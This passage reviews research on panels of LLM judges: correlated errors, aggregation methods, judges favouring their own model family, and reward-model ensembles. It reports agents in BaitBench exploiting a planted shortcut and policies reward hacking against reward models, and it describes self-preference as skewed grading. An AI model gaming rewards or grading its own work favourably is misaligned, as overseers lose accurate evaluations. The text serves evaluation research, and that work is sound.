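Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Three judges give 1.68 and five give 1.95, so going from five to nine adds less than a quarter of a vote. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

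The formula measures independence, not accuracy. A judge that answers at random makes errors unrelated to any other judge's, so replacing a good judge with a random one could raise the effective number of votes while making the panel less accurate.

### Nine judges from seven developers

Kohli's panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether a hypothesis follows from a statement, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three datasets. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The panel also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which the better answer is already known.

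| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

To predict the accuracy of an independent panel, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently from those rates. The predicted accuracy on MNLI is 94.0%, higher than the 87% from the two-option theorem, because wrong votes can split between two wrong labels.

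The average judge scored about 67.5% on MNLI. The panel scored 4.5 points higher, but only matched the best judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. An evaluator who had chosen Claude for its SNLI result would have got 68.3% on MNLI, less than the panel.

All nine judges were right on 290 MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same accuracies would all have been right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one. Shared errors make unanimity weaker evidence that a label is correct. When all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently.

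Using judges from different developers reduced correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Dropping Gemini, a judge of average accuracy, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

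Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or sampling with more randomness didn't help either, and the panel stayed at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli then replaced the majority vote with three other aggregation rules. The first, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, without labels. The second used human labels to weight judges by accuracy. The largest improvement from either was 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, or 11% of the shortfall, and Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. The third rule used labels to give less weight to judges with correlated errors. It closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. No rule could realistically close the full shortfall, because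 it compares the panel with hypothetical judges whose votes contain more information.

### Ambiguous items and human labels

Some of this shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the human majority. If 48 people label an item "neutral" and 45 label it "contradiction", nine judges that all choose "contradiction" are counted as making nine errors. Such items were common in the study, because Kohli drew a third of each sample from the items with the most human disagreement. That third contained 36 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the label counted as correct.

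Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where the correct answer doesn't depend on a vote, they had 1.99. Some of the correlation there may come from the judges' shared lean towards the answer shown first, and some from any mistakes in the answer key, which would make every good judge wrong at once.

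Kohli also calculated effective votes for people, using ten human labels drawn at random for each item. The ten labels amounted to only 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, because hard and ambiguous items reduce the number even among people. By the same formula, nine people would have 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 effective votes on the three datasets. The nine LLM judges had 60%, 49% and 36% fewer.

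This comparison favours the human annotators because the correct answer is whatever most of them chose, so a misconception that most of them share can't count as an error. Drawing the labels at random also hides any tendency of particular annotators to make the same mistakes.

### Predicting a jury's accuracy from one correlation

Yang and colleagues found that a single correlation predicts how much repeated votes from one judge improve its accuracy. In their model, the judge has a probability q of being right that differs from item to item. Across items, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1:

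q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's overall accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the errors in its repeated votes. If ρ is close to 0, the judge is about equally likely to be right on every item, and its votes are nearly independent. If ρ is close to 1, the judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on the others, so asking again changes nothing. The jury's predicted accuracy is the probability that more than half of the votes are right, averaged over q. For three votes, it is

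3 × (mean of q²) − 2 × (mean of q³)

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, any two are both right 75.2% of the time, and all three are right 72.5% of the time. Their majority vote is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent.

The test used four Qwen3 judges and four MiniMax judges on two sets of paired answers, LLMBar and PandaLM. Assuming the judges were independent gave a median prediction error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Including the correlation cut these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points, and no prediction was off by as much as 2 points. The correlations came from the same votes that the model then predicted, so the result shows that the model fits those votes well but doesn't test its predictions on new items.

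For juries of different models, Yang and colleagues report only that accuracy was lower than independent errors would predict. But their formula also fits Kohli's mixed panel well. Given an accuracy of 0.675 and a correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine judges will be right on 288 of the 1,000 MNLI items and all wrong on 47. The actual counts were 290 and 51. It also predicts that at least five judges will be right on 70.9% of items, close to the panel's actual accuracy of 72.0%. With an unlimited number of such judges, the predicted figure rises only to 71.9%.

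### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

When judges vote among several options, their errors reinforce each other only if they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

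More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers. They estimated by regression that two Helm models from different companies would choose the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% of the time if both were one standard deviation less accurate. Sharing a company added only about 2 percentage points on Helm. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it added about 7, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

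The agreement was even stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes alone.

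*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of model similarity that accounts for accuracy. Two highly accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To correct for this, CAPA takes the form of Cohen's kappa but replaces chance agreement with the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracies.

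Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% and would choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

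Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. This could be partly because strong models have only hard questions left to get wrong, and hard questions may have one especially tempting wrong option. But difficulty probably isn't the main cause, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Goel and colleagues warn that the trend could undermine juries of LLM judges. Both studies cover models available by early 2025. They use multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure shared preferences for length or style.

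Shared mistakes can also inflate the scores a judge gives. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Weaker models received credit when they made the same mistake as the judge, so judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges assess free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for the models' real accuracy. Choosing a judge from another developer therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

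### Why lower correlation may not mean fewer shared errors

Stronger judges can have more correlated errors and still share fewer of them, because they make fewer errors. For example, two judges that are each wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 15.3% of items. Two that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, are both wrong on 5.5%.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) separated these two influences in 15 open-weight models that judged true and false claims from five datasets. They read most verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another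 type, the correlation also fell, but this share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some of that rise came from two models that were the only ones from their families. They therefore appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the second probe gave 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. Across individual pairs and datasets, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring the errors that particular judges share on labelled items is therefore a better guide to choosing a panel than knowing who developed the judges.

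Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. The check then gives a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. It misses the other four shared errors because at least one model rejects the true claim. Once corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their direct answers, depending on the dataset.

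Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error still holds. The check works because it also uses the fact that exactly one of the two claims is true. Pairs of opposite claims are easy to write about facts but much harder to write about the quality of an essay.

### Aggregation that models the dependence

Correlated votes may contain information that a majority vote discards. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove this with an extreme case. Each judge votes yes half the time, whatever the right answer is, so a single vote gives no information about the answer. But the judges tend to vote the same way, whether yes or no, when the right answer is yes, and their votes are mixed when it is no. Any rule that treats the votes as independent can do no better than always guessing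 whichever answer is more often right. A rule based on how much the judges agree becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

Their method uses an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of votes a probability proportional to

exp(sum of h_j × v_j + sum of W_jk × v_j × v_k)

where v_j is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and the second sum covers every pair of judges. The number h_j reflects judge j's own tendency to vote yes. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies explain. The model has one set of these numbers for items whose right answer is yes and another for items whose right answer is no. By comparing the probabilities of the observed votes under the two sets, it estimates which answer is right.

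In one constructed example, judges 1 and 3 tend to vote together, while judge 2 tends to vote differently from both. When judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, a rule that uses every judge's error rates but treats the judges as independent gives a 97% probability that the answer is yes. The true probability is 4%, because this combination of votes is even rarer when the answer is yes than when it is no.

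Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is correct.

| Accuracy (%) | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4 | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82.0 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
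| Ising model, same couplings for both answers | 89.9 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 91.2 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

The better Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 10 points. Fitting the models required no human labels, but it used 2,500 items for relevance, 3,000 for toxicity and 1,000 for summaries. With ten judges, the version with separate couplings has 110 parameters to estimate for the judges alone, so a small evaluation may not have enough data to fit it.

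These gains challenge Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can extract a third vote from about 2.2 effective ones. The effective number of votes summarises only the average correlation, and a rule that uses the full pattern of agreement can extract more from the same votes. Kohli didn't test an Ising model. But Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their models with voting rules, not with the best single judge, which was the harder baseline in Kohli's study.

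The fitted couplings are also less discouraging for mixing developers, at least on some tasks. The average coupling on toxicity was 0.44 among Anthropic's judges and 0.30 between judges from different developers. On summaries the averages were 0.32 and 0.11, but on relevance they were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38.

CARE, the method by Zhao and colleagues, also works on numerical scores. It assumes that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One factor is quality, and the others are confounders such as length or style. CARE first calculates how each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges. It then separates these relationships into links between particular judges and patterns across the whole panel. For numerical scores, it treats the strongest panel-wide pattern as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

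With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE had a lower error than four other aggregation rules on all six scoring datasets. Across these datasets, its error was on average 17% lower than that of simple averaging. The largest reported reduction, 26.8% on the UltraFeedback dataset, is relative to a majority vote. Relative to simple averaging, the reduction on that dataset was 9%. On tasks with two possible verdicts, the version of CARE based on the strongest pattern did worse than simple averaging on three of six datasets, scoring 54.3% against 63.4% on one of them. A second version, designed for such tasks, beat simple averaging on all six.

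CARE reduces shared bias but does not remove it. Adding a fake citation to answers moved the panel's scores by 0.325 points on a ten-point scale with simple averaging and by 0.233 with CARE. Adding emojis and formatting moved them by 0.506 with simple averaging and by 0.375 with CARE.

The amount of data that CARE needs depends on how often quality and the confounder don't match. For the second version, Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the number of items to grow slightly faster than the number of judges. The required number also grows with the inverse square of the share of the rarest combination of the two, such as bad but long answers, so it quadruples if that share falls from 10% to 5%.

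If a confounder affects the scores more than quality does, CARE mistakes the confounder for quality, and more data can't correct this. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the factor that represents quality. BT-σ has a similar problem, as it can favour judges that share a bias towards longer answers.

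## Crossed experiments on judges that favour their own model family

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models rank their own and one another's answers to doctors' questions without showing them who wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers. That alone doesn't prove bias, because the other seven judges also ranked Opus first on average. A judge's high marks for its own family show a preference only if they are higher than the answers deserve, so an experiment needs a second measure of answer quality.

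A crossed design uses the other judges to measure the quality of each family's answers. Every judge grades answers from every family, including its own. Suppose judge A gives family A's answers an 8 and everyone else's a 6. If the other judges also score A's answers 2 points higher, those answers are probably better. If the others give every answer a 6, judge A favours its own family by 2 points.

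### The corrected estimator

*Who Judges Matters* applies this design to four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each of the 194 prompts has six pairs of answers, one for each pairing of families. Four judges compared every pair in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures only preference for answers from other models in the judge's family.

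An answer scores 1 if a judge picks it in both orders, 0 if the judge picks its rival both times and 0.5 if the two verdicts conflict. A judge's support for a family is that family's average score. One answer's gain is always the other's loss, so each judge's support averages 0.5 across the four families, however lenient the judge is. The support that judge j gives family c is then

0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

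where b_c is the strength of family c's answers in the eyes of the whole panel, and γ_jc is judge j's extra leaning towards that family. For each family, the four judges' leanings sum to zero.

The obvious statistic compares a judge's support for its own family f with its average support for the other three. This difference equals

4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

The term b_f makes a judge from a strong family look biased and can hide the bias of a judge from a weak one.

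The corrected statistic keeps the candidate family fixed and changes the judge. It takes the support that family f receives from its own judge and subtracts the average support that it receives from the other three. All four figures contain b_f, so it cancels. Since the leanings sum to zero, the other three judges' leanings average −γ_ff/3, and the difference is

γ_ff + γ_ff/3 = 4/3 × γ_ff

| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Naive statistic (points) | Corrected lift (points) |
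|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges have the same preference for their own family's answers, although the naive statistic makes Qwen's judge look the most biased and Yi's look impartial. The other judges also favoured Qwen's answers, which accounts for about half of the apparent bias of Qwen's judge. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers slightly less than average support, but the other judges gave them much less. The naive statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, compared with −0.24 for the corrected statistic. Four families are too few for the exact correlations to be reliable, but the algebra also shows that the naive statistic mixes ability with bias.

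The average lift was 6.7 points, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 8.4. Across 72 versions of the analysis, it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Those cases count as draws, so they can't reveal any preference. Among the consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, but these are a selected group in which some judges appear more often than others.

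The estimator measures quality by the other judges' verdicts. If all four judges favoured Qwen's style for reasons unrelated to quality, the estimator would count that as strength. *Who Judges Matters* therefore adds a check with human labels. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and including their verdicts in a regression barely changed the estimated family preference.

Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability in the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since some other feature of the text could make it both more predictable and more highly rated.

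### Changing the panel

Family preference matters most when candidates have close scores. In *Who Judges Matters*, the 6.7-point lift from family preference is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. The comparison is rough because the two scales aren't identical.

The study also compared the outcomes from other panels with those from the balanced panel of four. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. Using only Qwen judges changed 22.1% of outcomes, and using only Gemma judges changed 58.3%.

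These figures include more than family preference, because any change of judges alters some close verdicts. Gemma's judge, an extreme case, picked a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when the order changed, so much of its disagreement with the panel probably reflects position bias. The 18.5% measures how much the choice of judges matters, and family preference accounts for an unknown part of it.

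### Human scores as the standard

Human scores can reveal a preference that every judge on a panel shares. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected them for 5,364 answers that nine models wrote to 596 prompts. Three people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness, and the nine models rated the same answers. A regression then split each judge's score into

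judge's baseline + β × human score + self-bias + family bias + remainder

The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from other models in its family. β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human scores. For example, suppose β is 0.8, the baseline is 0 and the self-bias is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to an answer from an unrelated model and 0.65 to its own.

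GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness to the source. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, and the self-bias was about as large.

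Other differences between a judge's scores and people's scores can look like self-bias under this method. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do and also writes long answers, it will seem to favour itself. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates, but other features of style could still distort them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also replaced the human scores with the average scores of judges from a family excluded from the analysis. The pattern stayed much the same, which suggests that outside judges can sometimes replace human raters.

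### The same answer ranked by different judges

Ansari and colleagues used a similar comparison to the crossed study, but with ranks. Their eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, two from each, and every model answered 620 questions from practising doctors. For each answer, the measure is

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the result is +2. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest preference, at +2.94. It gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B had the weakest preference, at +0.32.

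A judge that raises its own answers by only a small amount in the rankings isn't necessarily impartial. The other judges already placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. Raw scores can also mislead, because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and everyone else's even lower ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher.

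Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show whether judges also favoured the other answer from their family. In simulated consultations with patients, the judges' preference for their own work was about half as strong, at +0.53 to +0.62 places. Doctors have not yet finished checking the answers, so some of these judges may have been right to disagree with the other seven.

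### Preference when the answer can be checked

Even clear criteria don't always prevent self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve judges whether programs would pass particular tests, and compared the answers with the real results. They divided how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5.

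GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it made few mistakes. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20, even though it is accurate overall. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, but it was zero in the easiest.

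*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much less favouritism towards a judge's own family. The team gave AI agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each agent had exploited the shortcut. To allow for differences in the judges' strictness, the team compared them on agents from neither family. The GPT judge flagged 4.7 percentage points more of those agents' runs than the Claude judge did. The gap was 5.6 points for Claude agents and 2.2 points for the GPT agent.

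Each judge was therefore slightly more lenient towards its own family, by 0.8 points for Claude and 2.5 for GPT, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Prasad and colleagues report them as −0.82 and +2.51, with opposite signs because both are changes in the same Claude-minus-GPT difference. With only two judges, the design also can't show whether the Claude judge is lenient to Claude or the GPT judge is harsh to it. An outside judge, GLM-5.2, flagged 59.5% of all runs, close to the two judges' average of 57.1%.

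Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no family preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded 24 exam questions with detailed rubrics, most of which included an official answer. Such evidence probably leaves less room for a judge's own preferences. The *BaitBench* judges also had strong evidence because they saw each agent's score on the hidden data. In the programming test, the criterion was exact, but the judge had to work out for itself whether the code met it.

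### Disagreements about which models are biased

The studies agree most about GPT judges, but their results conflict for Claude and Llama. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judges had scored as nearly equal. They counted how often each model chose its own answer whichever answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear preference either way.

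The table shows the direction of the bias for the largest model tested in each family, except where a model is named. "None" means the result was not statistically distinguishable from no bias.

| Study | GPT | Claude | Google | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues, own answers | For | For (3.5 Sonnet) | Not tested | Not tested | Against (3 8B) |
| *Who Judges Matters*, relatives' answers | Not tested | Not tested | For | For | For |
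| Pombal and colleagues, own programs | For | For | None | None | For |
| Pombal and colleagues, own medical answers | For | None | For | For | Against |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues, own answers | Not tested | Against | For | For | Against |
| Ansari and colleagues, own medical answers | For | For | For | For | Not tested |

Different model versions explain only some of the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own programs, showed no clear bias on medical answers and had the strongest bias against itself of the 20 models that Yang, Hu and colleagues tested. In their test, it chose its own answer consistently in 19% of the near-equal pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%.

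That last result may reflect the traits of Claude's answers more than a bias against them. The baseline comes from the same judge's verdicts on other pairs, so it doesn't show whether other judges would also have rejected Claude's answers. If Claude wrote short answers but preferred long ones, it would seem biased against itself even if every other judge made the same choices. Comparing several judges on the same answer avoids this problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were equally good, so any error they shared would also affect the result.

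### How far a panel dilutes the preference

Suppose judges from families A, B and C grade four candidates that all deserve 70 out of 100, and each judge adds 6 points for its own family.

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 70 | 70 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 76 | 70 | 72 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 76 | 72 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With judge A alone, candidate A would lead by 6 points. The panel reduces each judge's preference for its own family to 2 points. Candidates A, B and C each gain these 2 points because each has one judge from its own family on the panel, so the gaps between them don't change. Candidate D has no such judge, so it finishes 2 points behind. Rotating the judges gives the same averages over a large set.

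A larger panel helps only if it doesn't add more judges from the same family as the model being scored. One biased judge in nine adds 0.67 points, but three from the same family would again add 2. Biases also cancel fully only if the judges favour their own families equally strongly. With the lifts from the crossed study, a balanced panel of four would add 2.1 points to Gemma's score and 0.85 to Llama's, giving Gemma a net advantage of about 1.25 points.

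Voting can leave more bias than this arithmetic suggests. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18. GPT-5's own vote can't explain all the remainder, because the majority is wrong only if at least two other judges are wrong too. The judges made some of the same mistakes, and GPT-5's faults may have been harder for all of them to find.

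### Remedies

Hiding model names, the simplest remedy, did not reduce the bias in the medical study. On 200 questions, judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 places with the names hidden and by 1.15 with the names shown. Judges can respond to a familiar style without seeing a name. In the programming test, Pombal and colleagues found a self-preference ratio of 1.88 for programs that open-weight judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't.

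Excluding judges from a candidate's own model family removes the preference, but different panels then grade different candidates. Suppose judge A scores everyone 3 points too high, judge C scores everyone 3 points too low, and judge B is accurate. If every candidate deserves 70, candidate A averages 68.5 from judges B and C, while candidate C averages 71.5 from judges A and B. This 3-point gap is larger than the 2-point advantage that exclusion was meant to remove.

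An evaluator can correct for differences in leniency by using answers that all the judges grade. In the example, none of the three judges is from candidate D's model family, so all of them grade it, with scores of 73, 70 and 67. Subtracting the differences between these scores puts the judges on the same scale. Pairwise comparison avoids the leniency problem, but the evaluator has to exclude judges from both candidates' families. In the crossed study, this would have left two of the four judges for each pair and discarded half the judgments.

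Using only judges from outside the candidates' model families gives every candidate the same panel. *BaitBench* could do this with GLM-5.2 because none of its agents came from that family. A benchmark that covers every major developer may have only weaker judges left. Outside judges aren't necessarily neutral, since Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

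A balanced panel, with one judge from each candidate's family, keeps the strong judges and gives all candidates the same graders. It works best for a fixed set of candidates whose related judges have similar preferences. A new developer without a judge on the panel is at a disadvantage, and adding its model as a judge changes the panel for everyone. Reporting each candidate's score with and without its related judges would show whether its rank depends on them, as long as the comparison allows for differences in leniency between judges.

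Changing the judge's instructions may also help. Yang, Hu and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, which would shrink a 6-point preference to about 4 points.

An evaluator who has human scores can estimate a judge's preference for its own model family and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend. The estimate has to come from questions and answers similar to those being judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear bias towards its own medical answers, but a correction based on its programming verdicts would have lowered its scores for them.

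## Training experiments that use several judges as the reward

In experiments from 2023, combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, but some exploits survived because every model rewarded them. The evidence for prompted LLM judges is newer and weaker. In an October 2026 experiment, a policy trained on the average of two judges did worse than one trained on the better judge alone. A more elaborate combination beat the best single judge by 2.5 points. No published trial seems to have tested whether drawing a different LLM judge for each prompt slows reward hacking. The closest evidence comes from one trial that drew reward models at random and another that randomised the criteria in a rubric.

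### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

Reward models usually learn from human comparisons of pairs of answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, so that they could look up the true score of any answer. They used it to label the better answer in pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. All five started from the same language model and differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of their final layer.

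The team optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the five models, combining their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The third method, like the disagreement penalty discussed earlier, lowers an answer's score when the models disagree about it.

With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat the average single reward model. They raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean verdicts and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy verdicts, however, the gold score of answers selected by the mean eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, while the other two rules showed no such drop.

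Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance reduced it, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original policy. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be twenty times as large, which limited how much the policy improved. The variance penalty seems to have kept the policy away from answers that only some of the reward models overrated. With noisy verdicts, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty.

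The synthetic setting favours ensembles in one respect, because the small models learned from the gold model's verdicts, and any of its flaws that they picked up counted as true quality.

### Different pretraining and shared exploits

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human-labelled data and found that ensembles of reward models could still be exploited. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

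The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about answers selected by a search. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Changing the pretraining therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain, and changing only the fine-tuning removed less than half as much.

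Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining also selected better summaries. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the original policy. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single 3B reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five that shared their pretraining, and 90.0% with the mean of five that didn't. The aggregation rule mattered less, as the models with different pretraining still reached 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the lowest score.

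The next table shows the larger model's average score for Reddit summaries after reinforcement learning with the weakest drift penalty. Both ensembles use the mean.

| Reward used in training | 3B models | 770M models | 220M models |
|---|---|---|---|
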